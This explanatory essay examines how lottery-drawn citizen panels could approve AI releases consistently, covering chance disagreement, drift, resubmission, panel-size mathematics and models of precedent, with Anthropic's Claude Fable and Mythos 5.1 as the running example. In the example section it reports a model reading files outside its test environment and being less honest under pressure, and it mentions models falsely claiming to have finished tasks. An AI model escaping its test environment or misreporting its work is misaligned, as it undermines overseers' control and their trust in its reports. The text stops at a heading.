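# Consistency and precedent when rotating citizen panels approve AI releases

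## Rotating citizen panels and what consistency means for them

Sortition means choosing decision-makers by lottery instead of electing or appointing them. Organisers usually adjust the draw so the group resembles the wider population in traits such as age, sex, education and region. The people drawn hear evidence, question specialists, deliberate and reach a conclusion. Trial juries work roughly this way, and governments have used larger groups, called citizens' assemblies, to consider policy questions. Antoine Vergne's essay *Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse* cites France's Citizens' Convention for Climate of 2019–20, whose 150 members met for seven long weekends and produced 149 legal proposals.

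Some proposals would extend citizen panels to artificial intelligence. In the strongest version, a panel chosen by lot would hear evidence about an AI system and decide whether to approve its release, refuse it or attach conditions. A developer may release a system by opening it to everyone, selling access to selected customers, or publishing the model's files for anyone to download.

A new draw would normally replace the members of such a panel at the end of each term. DemocracyNext, an organisation that works on citizens' assemblies, argues that AI affects everybody, that not everybody can take part in every decision, and that a lottery lets the responsibility pass from one group to another. Short terms also leave lobbyists less time to cultivate members. But if a panel refuses a system in spring and a similar one arrives in autumn, the original members will have left, and their successors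 may see it differently.

Consistency here means that similar cases get similar decisions. When two decisions differ, someone must be able to point to the difference between the cases that explains it, so a panel can change its answer and still be consistent.

### Who approves releases now

No citizen panel appears to have the power to approve or refuse an AI release. Developers decide for themselves, within whatever law applies to them. Anthropic decides whether to release its own models, though its *System Card* (2026), the safety report that accompanied two of them in September, says that outside evaluators contribute to its "launch decision-making".

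Hélène Landemore's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* (2026) reviews companies' main attempts to consult the public. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, gathered principles from about 1,000 Americans and used them to refine a model. OpenAI funded ten teams that year to build ways of collecting public input. Meta's 2022 forum brought nearly 6,500 people from 32 countries into small online groups to discuss harassment in virtual reality. All of these exercises produced opinions or principles, and the company decided what to do with them. Landemore, a political theorist and a leading designer of citizens' assemblies, now wants a worldwide consultation that would end in a global assembly and a constitution for AI. No court could enforce that constitution, so companies would be bound to it only by concern for their reputations.

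Two British groups came closer to examining particular systems or to asking for a lasting role. In Greater Manchester, nine residents trained for two days and then questioned businesses and researchers who pitched AI products to them over four sessions, according to Manchester Metropolitan University's *Research summary*. This was close to case-by-case review, but the organisers recruited the nine at public roadshows, not by lottery, and the group could only make recommendations.

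The other group, the People's Panel on AI, followed the UK's AI Safety Summit in November 2023. Its eleven members came from across England and worked for a week. *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 5* (Davies, 2023) lists their seven recommendations, one of which was to retain the panel "to keep public voice live in a fast-changing AI landscape". The members argued that citizens already make grave decisions as jurors. A research project called Public Voices in AI later worked with the panel, according to UKAIRS, a British AI research symposium, but this gave the panel no authority over releases. Retaining the same people would also preserve their memory of earlier cases at the expense of rotation.

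### Proposals for panels with more power

*Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (Frazier, 2026) sets out the most detailed plan for handing decisions from one group of citizens to the next. Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas, proposes a council of 100 randomly selected Americans who would serve for two years after three months of briefing. They would choose three "constitutions", which state the values an AI model should follow, from candidates submitted by developers, research groups and members of the public with 100,000 signatures. A developer that wanted federal contracts would have to train its model to follow one of the three. It could still release any other model to everyone else, so the council would set a condition for government purchasing but would not approve releases.

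Under Frazier's plan, a later council could keep, amend or replace its predecessor's constitutions without having to explain the change. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, would provide continuity between councils. It would vet the training material, assess the candidate texts, watch for new risks and reconvene the council when AI capabilities outgrow a constitution. CAISI would have no vote on the constitutions, but it would influence nearly everything the members read.

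A more radical design is the Artificial Intelligence Regulation Authority (AIRA). The document describing it names no author, but Yale students probably wrote it, since its bibliography cites a lecture that Landemore gave at Yale in February 2023 and includes a link through Yale's library system. AIRA would gather six people from each of 195 countries, 1,170 in all, for two weeks at a time. They would write rules for AI companies and pass them by a two-thirds vote. The whole assembly would then disband, and a new one would replace it when the agenda required.

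The proposal rejects staggered replacement because full rotation gives every member an equal term. To the objection that each assembly would be starting anew, it answers that two weeks allow a week of learning before a week of deliberation, and that there will be "continuity of the experts". Those experts could not vote, and companies, universities and research institutions would nominate them. The assembly would therefore rely for much of its institutional memory on people the regulated firms had helped choose. Under AIRA, citizens would write the rules, but a separate committee of 25 appointees, confirmed by the assembly rather than drawn by lottery, would issue rulings on individual companies, which is the work most like a release decision.

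Vergne sketches several juries working in parallel, one on "Safety Review" and others on economic transition, rights and global commons. A meta-jury would resolve conflicts between juries sitting at the same time, but the sketch does not cover what happens when this year's safety jury disagrees with last year's. An open ledger would record every hearing, vote and expert brief. A later jury could use it to find out what its predecessor heard and how it voted, but a vote count would not show why the majority voted as it did.

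There is also a case for giving citizens a narrower job. Assemblies are well suited to stating what a society values and how much risk it will bear, and to judging afterwards whether institutions kept within those terms. Diagnosing a technical incident requires speed and specialist knowledge, and may involve information too dangerous to circulate, so assemblies are poorly suited to it. In an emergency, officials would act within limits that an assembly had set in advance. A release decision requires both a technical finding about whether a safeguard withstands attack and a value judgment about whether the remaining risk is worth taking. Leaving the technical finding to specialists would give panels less to disagree about, but the problem of consistency would remain, because the value judgment is where randomly drawn people can most reasonably differ.

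### An example: Claude Fable and Claude Mythos

On 1 September 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026) describes them as "the same model, but with different levels of safeguards". The system card confirms that they have the same weights, the learned numbers that determine a model's behaviour. Fable 5.1 is open to general use, and its safeguards block certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5.1 relaxes some of those safeguards for vetted people and organisations.

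The safety evidence was mixed. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon, but that it could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. It held the second judgment "with some uncertainty". The model gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models and was less honest under pressure, but it was less likely than earlier models to ignore explicit constraints or falsely claim that it had finished a task. An outside tester also saw it exploit a flaw in its test environment to read files outside that environment. Anthropic rated the incident as low in severity.

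An upgrade followed ten weeks later, on 9 November, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2* (2026). Goel's *Anthropic launches Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 with faster AI capabilities* reports Anthropic's view that Fable's biology and cybersecurity safeguards are as robust as before and that serious risks from misalignment (behaviour at odds with what people intend) remain low. Business Today's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* adds the company's estimate that unnecessary safety blocks fell by around 55% in early testing. Fable's score on FrontierSWE v2, a test of programming by AI agents, rose from 56.3% to 69.9%, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. Mythos 5.2 also finds more software vulnerabilities than earlier models.

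If each of these releases had needed a citizen panel's approval, a September panel would have ruled on Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, and a newly drawn November panel would have ruled on the upgrade.

The September panel would first have had to decide whether Fable and Mythos were one case or two. Two cases are alike or unalike only in relation to the reasons for deciding them. If the panel worried mainly about how the model itself behaves, the shared weights would be a strong reason to treat Fable and Mythos alike. If it worried about misuse, it could consistently approve Fable and refuse Mythos, since their safeguards and users differ. The panel's reasons would also matter when Fable 5.1 was upgraded to 5.2. If the panel had refused 5.1 because it doubted the biology safeguards, the same doubt would apply to 5.2, which is a more capable model. If it had objected that the safeguards blocked too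 much legitimate work, the upgrade would resolve much of the objection.

### Three reasons why decisions may differ

**Chance disagreement** occurs when panels reach different decisions on the same case only because the lottery drew different people. For example, two September panels might receive the same file on Mythos 5.1. One might refuse approval because more of its members are alarmed by the test-environment incident, while the other approves because more of its members care about the model's use in medical research. This can happen even if both lotteries are fair.

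**Drift** is a gradual change in a body's standards as new members replace old ones. Panels drawn independently from a public whose views stay the same would vary around a steady standard, so a lasting trend needs another cause. The kind of people who accept the invitation may change over the years, or the staff may alter their briefings. Panels may also take the last approved model as their baseline and accept a little more risk each time. Anthropic released versions 5, 5.1 and 5.2 in June, September and November, and a panel could easily find each one only slightly riskier than the last. After enough small steps, a later panel might approve a system that the first would have refused, even though nobody had decided to relax the standard.

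A **justified change** in a panel's decisions follows a change in the models or in the evidence about them. For example, in its September system card, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from very low to low, because recent incidents in cybersecurity evaluations had left it less certain. A panel that approved one model under the earlier rating could refuse a very similar model under the later one and still be consistent.

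Inconsistency is a fault when it comes from chance disagreement or drift, but not when the change is justified. A panel that repeats an old approval despite new evidence against it makes a mistake. The case is harder when the public becomes more or less willing to bear risk. A panel that represents the public should reflect that change, but outsiders could not tell it from drift unless the panel said openly that it was applying a new standard.

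If the September panel refuses and the November panel approves, one cannot tell from the outcomes alone whether the cause was chance, drift or justified change. One would isolate chance by giving the same file to several panels at the same time. Drift would show only if successive panels judged one unchanged file over years and their answers moved in one direction. Recognising justified change requires knowing which facts each panel relied on.

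### Resubmission and the costs of inconsistency

Because panels can disagree by chance, a developer whose release is refused can improve its odds by resubmitting it, unchanged or nearly so, to a later panel. Suppose that each new panel has the same probability *p* of approving a given system and ignores earlier refusals. The chance that at least one of *n* panels approves it is then 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is 20%, that chance reaches about 49% by the third attempt and 67% by the fifth. These figures are only illustrative, but resubmission generally favours release, because developers have a reason to come back after a refusal and none after an approval. A ban on identical resubmissions would not help much, since developers update their models every few months and can present a small revision as a new case.

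The most serious consequence is that the public is exposed to a risk that an earlier panel refused on its behalf. How long the exposure lasts depends on how the system is released. Nobody can recall files that other people have already downloaded, but a company can withdraw a system that runs on its own computers. Anthropic, for example, suspended access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after their launch and later restored it.

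Inconsistency between panels also harms developers, some more than others. One company may lose months of sales when a panel refuses its system, while a more lenient panel approves a competitor's comparable one. Unlike large firms, small ones may not be able to afford to apply again. A consistent standard, even a strict one, is easier for developers to work with than a variable one, because engineers know in advance what they must build.

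Third, inconsistent decisions weaken the panel's authority. A few dozen or a few hundred people may decide for millions only if they represent them fairly. *AI and Democratic Publics*, an essay sceptical of such bodies, calls them "lossy representations" of the public, meaning that they keep its main features but lose some details. People can accept some loss of detail as long as another draw would probably have given the same answer. When two panels give opposite answers to the same question, at least one has failed to give the answer the public would have reached on the same evidence. The losing side can then reasonably blame the lottery. Some democrats would still accept a good deal of variation because they think each panel should be free to decide afresh.

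### Four possible remedies

If each panel published written reasons, setting out the facts and considerations behind its decision, a later panel could check whether its own case differs in a way that mattered to the earlier one. A searchable precedent register, containing past decisions with their facts and reasons, would let panel members, developers and critics find cases that resemble a new one. Overlapping terms, under which only part of a panel leaves at a time, would keep some of the people who made the last decision on the panel for the next, as some permanent citizens' assemblies already do. A secretariat of permanent staff would prepare cases, brief members, draft texts and keep the register, and would carry knowledge from one panel to another.

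How much the first two remedies achieve depends on how strongly earlier decisions bind later panels. A precedent is a decision that later panels must follow or, in the milder form called presumptive precedent, must follow unless they state a reason not to. Under presumptive precedent, a November panel could still reverse a September refusal, but it would have to state what had changed or what the September panel got wrong.

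The secretariat's permanent staff may end up steering the decision through the comparisons they choose. For example, a refusal of Mythos 5.1 counts against the next Fable if staff file Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 as a single model, but not if they file them as two products.

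## How often two random panels would disagree

The chance that two panels reach different decisions on the same file depends on the size of the panels, the number of votes needed for approval, and how divided the public would be if everyone had heard the case. Under simple assumptions, probability theory gives this chance exactly.

### The basic formula

Let *p* be the share of the public who would vote to approve after hearing the whole case. A member drawn at random then approves with probability *p*. The number of approvals on a panel of *n* members follows the binomial distribution, which also describes the number of heads in *n* tosses of a weighted coin. If approval needs at least *m* votes, the panel approves with probability

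*q* = Σ C(*n*, *k*) *p*ᵏ (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed from *k* = *m* to *k* = *n*,

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* members out of *n*. (The resubmission formula in the previous section used the letter *p* for this panel-level probability.) Two independent panels disagree if the first approves and the second refuses, which has probability *q*(1 − *q*), or if the reverse happens, which is equally likely. The rate of chance disagreement is therefore 2*q*(1 − *q*). It peaks at 50%, when a panel is as likely to approve as to refuse.

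If 55% of the informed public would approve a release, a panel of 25 that decides by simple majority (at least 13 votes) approves it with probability 69.4%. Two such panels disagree with probability 2 × 0.694 × 0.306, or about 42%. The table gives the rate for other cases.

| Share of the public who would approve | Majority, 25 members | Majority, 101 members | Majority, 501 members | Four-fifths, 25 members |
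|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | under 1% |
| 52% | 49% | 45% | 30% | under 1% |
| 55% | 42% | 26% | 2% | 2% |
| 60% | 26% | 4% | under 1% | 6% |
| 70% | 3% | under 1% | under 1% | 31% |
| 80% | under 1% | under 1% | under 1% | 47% |
| 90% | under 1% | under 1% | under 1% | 6% |

Under majority rule the figures are symmetrical, so 45% support gives the same rate as 55%.

Disagreement is common only when public support, *p*, is near the approval threshold. The share of a panel's *n* members who vote to approve typically differs from *p* by about √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). This standard error is about 10 percentage points for 25 members, 5 for 101 and a little over 2 for 501. Two panels disagree about 27% of the time if support is one standard error from the threshold, and about 4% of the time if it is two. Halving the range of support in which disagreement is common takes four times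 as many members.

The overall rate would depend on how many cases were close calls. If support ran evenly from 0% to 100% across cases, two majority-rule panels would disagree on about 11% of them with 25 members, 6% with 101 and 2.5% with 501. Nobody knows how support would actually be spread across AI releases. Resubmission would probably raise the rate of disagreement, since a developer has more reason to resubmit a system that was narrowly refused than one that had little support. If 45% of the informed public would approve a system, a vote of that whole public would refuse it, but three attempts before 25-member panels would win at least one approval about 67% of the time. The figure is 40% with 101 members and 4% with 501.

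A supermajority rule changes which systems panels disagree about. If 20 of 25 members must approve, panels almost always refuse a system that 55% of the public supports, so two panels rarely disagree about it. But they disagree 47% of the time about a system with 80% support, and adding members would not help because public support equals the approval threshold. The rule does protect against resubmission when the public is moderately divided. At 55% support, the chance that at least one of three attempts succeeds is less than 3%. However, panels also refuse many systems that most people would accept.

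The formula also leaves out approval with conditions, which gives panels another way to disagree. If approval, refusal and conditional approval were equally likely, two panels would disagree two-thirds of the time.

### Who the lottery draws

*City Sampling for Citizens' Assemblies* (2025) describes how organisers usually post invitations to a large random sample, then select panel members from those who volunteer. Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues (2020) point out that only a fraction of the people invited are willing to serve, and that some groups accept more often than others. So *p* is the share of approvers among the kind of people who end up on panels, not among the whole public. Two panels could agree almost every time and both still differ from the public's view.

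Organisers reduce some of this chance disagreement by stratifying. In the simplest version, defined in *Maximally Random Sortition* (2026), they divide people into groups, or strata, and draw a fixed number at random from each. This helps when the strata hold different views. Suppose a panel of 20 is drawn from a population that is half women, and 90% of women and 10% of men hold a certain opinion. Under a plain lottery, the number of members who hold it has a variance of 20 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 5. Reserving ten seats for each sex lowers the variance to 10 × 0.9 × 0.1 + 10 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 1.8. If the opinion is equally common among women and men, reserving seats does not change the variance.

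Benadè, Gölz and Procaccia (2019), in *No Stratification Without Representation*, prove that stratifying can hardly do harm. With suitable rounding of seat numbers, it raised the variance by a factor of at most about 1.03 in their test data, and this upper bound approaches 1 as the population grows. Stratifying brought modest gains in simulated panels of 50 drawn from US survey data, judged by how well the panels represented opinions not used in the draw. Randomly chosen strata usually helped about as much as adding one seat. Strata that a person had chosen carefully helped more than adding four seats in four of six tests. Four extra seats on a panel of 50 is an 8% improvement, which would lower the disagreement rate between two panels of 101 members at 55% support from about 26% to 25%.

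Demographic traits often predict opinions too weakly for demographic quotas to make a panel's opinions much more representative. In *Understanding Human Perception of Representation in Citizens' Assemblies*, Kalayci, Varsamis and colleagues (2026) drew 250 simulated panels of 40 from 1,151 British survey respondents and compared each panel's levels of concern about climate change with the pool's. Under a plain lottery, about 9.4% of the average panel would have had to switch to another level of concern to match the pool. With quotas on seven demographic traits, the figure was 9.5%, and adding party affiliation lowered it only to 9.1%. Quotas on climate concern itself lowered it to 3.5%.

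A quota on attitudes to AI might therefore improve consistency more than further quotas on age or region. It would help only as far as people's starting attitudes predict their final votes, and Benadè and colleagues note that informed opinions emerge only during deliberation. They also prove that, if everyone has an equal chance of selection, a lottery that gives steadier representation to people with one opinion must give less steady representation to people with some other opinion. *Maximally Random Sortition* reports that some quota software draws from only a tiny fraction of the possible panels, so the binomial rate could be too high or too low for that software, depending on which people it tends to seat together.

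### Influence, experts and briefings

The binomial formula assumes that members vote independently, but they spend days talking to one another. The Condorcet jury theorem makes the same assumption. It states that if each voter is more likely to be right than wrong, a majority becomes more reliable as the group grows. *More, better or different?* (2024) notes that the theorem can still hold with some dependence, provided that the average correlation between pairs of voters stays low. Deliberation and shared sources of information both create correlation, and *On the probability of the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (2021) points out that adding voters achieves little once correlation is high.

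In Karge's model (*Bridging Dependence*, 2026), each member follows an opinion leader with probability π and otherwise votes independently. The leader does not vote, so the role fits an expert witness or a facilitator, and roughly fits a forceful member. If the leader is as likely as anyone else to favour a given answer, the votes of any two members have a correlation of π².

The model concerns right and wrong answers, but the same arithmetic applies to approving and refusing. Suppose 55% of the public would approve, π is 20%, and each panel has its own leader. A member then approves with probability 64% if the leader approves and 44% if not. Two panels of 101 would disagree about 48% of the time, compared with 26% if members voted independently. Two panels of 501 would disagree 49% of the time, compared with 2%. The correlation is only 0.04, yet the larger panel loses nearly all its advantage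 because its majority almost always follows the leader.

Karge gives no estimate of π for real panels, so the 20% is an assumption. How people talk to one another also matters. *Generalizing Condorcet's Jury Theorem to Social Networks* (2025) explains that in models where people revise their views after hearing from others, a large group can still converge on the truth if nobody keeps a dominant share of the influence. This is a reason to use small discussion groups and change their membership from session to session.

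If both panels listen to the same leader, the effect reverses. In the example above, two panels of 101 that share a lead expert would disagree only about 9% of the time. That is less often than panels of independent voters would, but only because both panels relied on the same person. A low rate of disagreement can therefore reflect a strong secretariat as easily as settled public opinion.

Influence among members can also hide how close a case was. If members of the minority gradually adopt the initial majority's view, a 13–12 split may end as a 22–3 vote. Another randomly drawn panel could have started at 12–13 and ended at 3–22, so a lopsided final vote is weak evidence that a second panel would have agreed.

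A shared briefing similarly changes *p* for both panels at once, and reduces disagreement if it moves opinion away from the threshold, whether or not it is accurate. If the briefings differ, the panels have different approval probabilities, *q*₁ and *q*₂, and disagree with probability *q*₁(1 − *q*₂) + *q*₂(1 − *q*₁). If the public is evenly split, and one briefing raises support to 55% while the other lowers it to 45%, two panels of 25 would disagree 58% of the time, two panels of 101 would disagree 74% of the time, and two panels of 501 would disagree 98% of the time. Most of this disagreement comes from the briefings rather than the chance of the draw. Larger panels therefore need more uniform briefings, because increasing a panel's size averages out the luck of the draw but does not reduce the staff's influence.

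The calculations show the direction of each effect, but measuring its size in practice would require experiments that give the same case to several real panels.

### What overlapping terms change

Overlapping terms make consecutive panels more alike on purpose. To see by how much, give each person a leaning on the case, a number that varies across the public with variance σ². A panel's average leaning is the sum of its members' leanings divided by *n*. If two consecutive panels share a fraction *s* of their members, the shared members cancel out when one average is subtracted from the other. What remains is the leanings of (1 − *s*)*n* newcomers minus those of (1 − *s*)*n* leavers, all divided by *n*. Since newcomers and leavers are independent draws, the variance of the difference is

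2(1 − *s*)*n*σ²/*n*² = 2(1 − *s*)σ²/*n*.

A panel of 24 might replace its eight longest-serving members each term, roughly as the standing Citizens' Council does in Ostbelgien, the German-speaking part of Belgium. Consecutive panels would then share 16 members, so *s* is two-thirds and the variance is σ²/36, a third of the σ²/12 for two separately drawn panels. If each leaning is a yes-or-no vote and the public is evenly split, the typical gap in support is 8 percentage points between consecutive panels and 14 between separately drawn ones.

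Decisions also become steadier. If a panel is as likely to approve a case as to refuse it, the rate of disagreement is arccos(*s*)/π under a normal approximation, where π is now the ordinary constant. The rate is 27% for consecutive panels and 39% for panels two terms apart. After the third replacement, none of the original 24 members remain and the rate returns to 50%.

Overlap therefore makes change more gradual but does not keep the standard from shifting. Each panel's average leaning still varies around the public's with variance σ²/*n*, as it would without overlap, so no single decision becomes more representative, and the effect of an unusual draw lasts longer. If later volunteers are more tolerant of risk than earlier ones, the panel will become more tolerant too, in three steps instead of one. A refused developer could wait for full turnover, which would take nine months if a third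 of the members left every quarter.

The formula assumes that returning members keep their views and do not sway newcomers. New evidence may change returning members' minds, which weakens the effect of overlap. If newcomers defer to returning members and adopt their habits, the effect is stronger, and a standard, even a mistaken one, could remain in use after everyone who first set it has left.

### What recent proofs cover

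Computer scientists have recently begun to ask how large a panel must be to stand in for the public. Brustle, Fioravanti and colleagues (2025), in *The Panel Complexity of Sortition*, place people and options in an abstract space, where distance measures how much a person dislikes an option. The panel picks the option with the smallest total distance from its members. Let *D* be the public's average distance from the option that suits it best. For any number *T* greater than 2, a randomly drawn panel of

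2 log(1/δ) / log(*T*²/(4(*T* − 1)))

members will choose an option within *T* × *D* of the best one, except with probability δ. The size of the population does not appear in the formula, so on this measure a large country needs no bigger a panel than a small one.

The theorem applies to a yes-or-no decision if each person is at distance 0 from the answer they prefer and 1 from the other. The chance that a panel decides against the public's majority is then at most (4*p*(1 − *p*))ⁿᐟ². With 55% support, keeping that chance to 5% takes about 600 members under this bound, though the exact binomial calculation shows that about 270 are enough. Two such panels would disagree in at most 9.5% of cases. As support approaches 50%, the required size grows without limit. Brustle and colleagues show that this is unavoidable, since at *T* = 2 the guarantee fails for panels of any size. They assume a plain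 lottery and leave stratified selection as an open problem.

Another of their results is that when a panel divides a budget among several projects, the panel size needed for a given accuracy grows roughly in proportion to the number of projects. If the conditions attached to an AI release behave like budget items, which the panel can set higher or lower, doubling the number of conditions would roughly double the number of members needed.

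Caragiannis, Micha and Peters (2024), in *Can a Few Decide for Many?*, use a related measure called metric distortion. It divides the public's expected total distance from the panel's choice by the smallest total distance that any option could achieve, so a perfect score is 1. To reach a distortion of 1 + ε with *m* options, a plain lottery needs a panel size proportional to log(*m*/ε)/ε². A long list of options therefore adds little to the required size.

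Panels can have low distortion and still disagree often. In the example of 25 members and 55% support, the distortion is only about 1.07, but two panels disagree 42% of the time. Distortion counts a wrong decision in a close case as a small loss because nearly as many people want that decision as oppose it. This is a reasonable way to judge one panel, but it is little help in judging whether two developers with similar systems and opposite results were treated fairly.

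A plain lottery will also occasionally produce a very unrepresentative panel. Caragiannis and colleagues show that a selection method called Fair Greedy Capture keeps the loss within a fixed factor for every panel it can draw. But it requires each person's position in the space, which for an AI release would include views that people form only during the hearing.

*Temporal Panel Selection in Ongoing Citizens' Assemblies* (Kalaycı and Micha, 2026) examines how to select successive panels. The aim is for each panel to represent every sufficiently large group, and for the series to represent smaller groups as seats accumulate, while everyone keeps an equal chance of selection. In the paper's example, one group is half the population, another is a quarter, and two more are an eighth each. A panel of four gives two seats to the first group and one to the second, and the last seat alternates between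 the two small groups. The paper's algorithm can meet both representation aims, but the guarantee weakens by about a factor of four with each added panel. If only the accumulated membership has to be representative, the guarantee stays within a constant factor regardless of the number of panels.

This framework does not cover overlapping terms, because nobody serves on more than one panel. It also does not model decisions, where fair representation over time may conflict with consistency. Suppose approval needs three of the four votes, the largest group supports a release, and the second group opposes it. Whoever holds the last seat then decides the outcome. If the two small groups disagree, one panel approves the system and the other refuses it, even though the selection worked as intended. In all of these models, later panels do not know what earlier ones decided.

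## What following precedent would require of a panel

A panel that can read its predecessors' decisions must work out when one of them settles the case in front of it. The simplest approach is to treat each past decision as a rule, like a clause in a statute, so that refusing one model that could help someone make a weapon bans all such models. In *Do precedents create rules?* (2005), Grant Lamond argues that this fits badly with what common-law courts do. Judges often *distinguish* a precedent, declining to apply it because the new case differs in some way that matters. Lamond sees a precedent as one court's judgment about the balance of reasons in its own case, which later courts must treat as correct when they make their own decisions.

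John Horty, a philosopher at the University of Maryland, built on this idea in his *reason model* of precedent, which he defends again in *Supporting the Reason Model* (2025). He also describes a simpler *result model*. Horty had courts in mind, but a citizen panel could use either model if it recorded its facts, outcome and reason.

### Horty's result and reason models

In both models, as Mullins explains in *Distinguishing and Reinterpreting in the Reason Model of Precedent* (2026), a case consists of *factors*, which are facts that favour one outcome or the other. Suppose the September panel refused Mythos 5.1 after finding two factors on each side:

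- *Weapons help* (against release): the model could help people make known chemical or biological weapons.
- *Test escape* (against release): it read files outside its test environment.
- *Vetted access* (for release): only approved people and organisations could use it.
- *Follows constraints* (for release): it was less likely than earlier models to ignore explicit constraints.

The panel gave weapons help as its reason for refusing.

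The result model uses only a precedent's facts and outcome. *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* (2025) calls this *a fortiori* reasoning, in which a new case must come out the same way as a precedent if every difference between them leaves the argument for that outcome at least as strong. Let *F* be the factors that favoured the precedent's outcome and *A* the factors against it, and let *F*′ and *A*′ be the factors for and against that same outcome in the new case. The precedent settles the new case if *F* ⊆ *F*′ and *A*′ ⊆ *A*, where ⊆ means "is contained in".

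The reason model also uses the panel's stated reason, *R*, which must consist of factors in *F*. In its decision, the panel ranked *R* above every combination of factors in *A*. Adding factors on the same side cannot weaken a reason, so any larger set of such factors that contains *R* also ranks above those combinations. A later panel may decide either way as long as it does not reverse any of these rankings. By refusing in September, the panel ranked weapons help above vetted access, above following constraints, and above the two together.

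| Later case | Against release | For release | Result model | Reason model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5.1, opened to everyone | weapons help, test escape | follows constraints | must refuse | must refuse |
| A successor to Mythos that stays inside its test environment | weapons help | vetted access, follows constraints | may approve | must refuse |
| Fable 5.1, whose safeguards block dangerous biology tasks | weapons help, test escape | follows constraints, blocking safeguards | may approve | may approve, if blocking safeguards are part of the reason |

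Both models of precedent require a new panel to refuse to open Mythos 5.1 to everyone, because doing so removes an advantage and adds none. The models differ on the successor. Under the result model, the new panel is free to decide either way, because the case against the successor is weaker than the case against Mythos 5.1. Under the reason model, the new panel must refuse it, because the September panel already found that help with weapons outweighs both of the successor's advantages, and it has no others.

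A panel can distinguish Fable 5.1 from the Mythos precedent. The two have the same weights, but Fable's blocking safeguards were not among the facts of the Mythos case, so the panel that refused Mythos did not rank them. A panel that approves Fable because of those safeguards adds a new ranking in which blocking safeguards outweigh weapons help and test escape combined.

That new ranking would apply to more cases than the panel might intend. A later panel would have to approve another model with such safeguards even if that model followed constraints no better than its predecessors. If the Fable panel had named both factors as its reason, the precedent would not cover that model. Mullins notes that a reason with more factors constrains later decisions less, because fewer new cases contain all of them.

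### Ways around a precedent

AI releases differ in many respects, so the result model would rarely decide a case. If a new release differs from a precedent on five factors, and each difference is equally likely to strengthen or weaken the case for the earlier outcome, all five will strengthen it only one time in 32. The reason model constrains panels more, but a panel can still depart from a precedent by citing a single new factor, which a developer can easily supply.

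Yes-or-no factors also ignore degree. Fable 5.2 scored well above Fable 5.1 on a programming test, but a factor called "good at programming" would apply equally to both. A register could instead record the measured level of each factor. A refusal would then apply to any later model at least as dangerous on every measure that supported the refusal, unless the later model had some new advantage.

Mullins examines another way around a precedent, which he calls restrictive reinterpretation. A November panel that wanted to approve the successor to Mythos could claim that the September refusal really rested on weapons help and test escape together. Since the successor did not escape, the precedent would no longer apply. Mullins proves that if courts may do this without limit, the reason model collapses into the result model, where the facts and outcome of a case constrain later courts but its stated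 reason does not. Horty regards the practice as overruling in disguise. Mullins also treats it as overruling, but of a limited kind, because it leaves the earlier outcome in place and can add to the stated reason only factors present in the earlier case.

The remedy is to make each panel working under presumptive precedent declare whether it is following a precedent, distinguishing it by naming a new factor, or departing from it and saying why. Narrowing the reason given in September would count as a departure.

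Precedents can also conflict. Suppose a December panel, unaware of the September refusal, approves the version of Mythos 5.1 that is open to everyone. If Anthropic then resubmitted the original, the September decision would require refusal, but the December decision would require approval, because the original has every advantage of the open version plus vetted access. *When Precedents Clash* (2024) would discard a decision that ignored a binding precedent from a higher court. Citizen panels would all have the same rank, so their founding rules would need to specify whether a decision that overlooks a precedent loses its force. It probably should, because otherwise a panel could avoid explaining a departure from precedent by not looking for earlier decisions.

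### What a register must record

Both models assume that a later panel can reconstruct the earlier case, so the register would need at least these entries:

| Entry | What a later panel needs it for |
|---|---|
| Version tested | To tell whether the new system is the same, a revision or a different model |
| Safeguards | To compare the protections that were running during the tests |
| Access conditions | To compare who could use the system and how |
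| Evidence | To see who ran each test, when, and by what method |
| Factors and stated reason | To work out which considerations the panel ranked above which |
| Vote | To judge how easily another draw could have gone the other way |
| Dissent | To see which arguments the majority heard and rejected |
| Expiry or review date | To know whether the decision still counts |

One product name can cover several versions of a model. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, lists Claude Opus 4.6 under at least five identifiers, which differ in how much reasoning the model may do before it answers. It also lists pre-release versions of GPT-5.5 Pro as well as the released one. Epoch gives all the entries for one model the same capability score, which is suitable for tracking progress. A safety finding might not carry over as easily, because a model that refuses a dangerous request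 in one setting may comply in another.

The register should mark each factor as present, absent or untested. Mullins considers a court that has no information on whether a passenger's animal was on a leash. It is not always sound to assume from this that there was no leash. Likewise, "no test escape" could mean that skilled testers tried for weeks to provoke one or that nobody tried. A factor that favors one side also doesn't always help the other side when it is absent. In Mullins's example, a company accused of stealing trade secrets is worse off if it bribed a rival's employee, but gains nothing if it did not.

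Dissents matter because a later panel can distinguish its case from an earlier one only by a factor that the earlier case lacked. Suppose Mythos 5.1 was valuable for vaccine research, but the September majority left this out of its reasons. A November panel could then present that value as a new factor. A dissent that mentioned it would show that the September panel had already weighed it. Some of the evidence, such as a working method for defeating a safeguard, would be too dangerous to publish, so later panels would need access to a confidential part of the register.

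The vote count shows how reliably a panel's decision reflects informed public opinion. If all levels of support among the informed public are equally likely beforehand and 25 members vote independently, a 13–12 vote gives only a 58% chance that most of the informed public agrees with the panel, while an 18–7 vote gives about 99%. Since discussion can turn a close split into a lopsided one, the register should record both the final vote and a private ballot taken before members confer.

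### How fast a precedent ages

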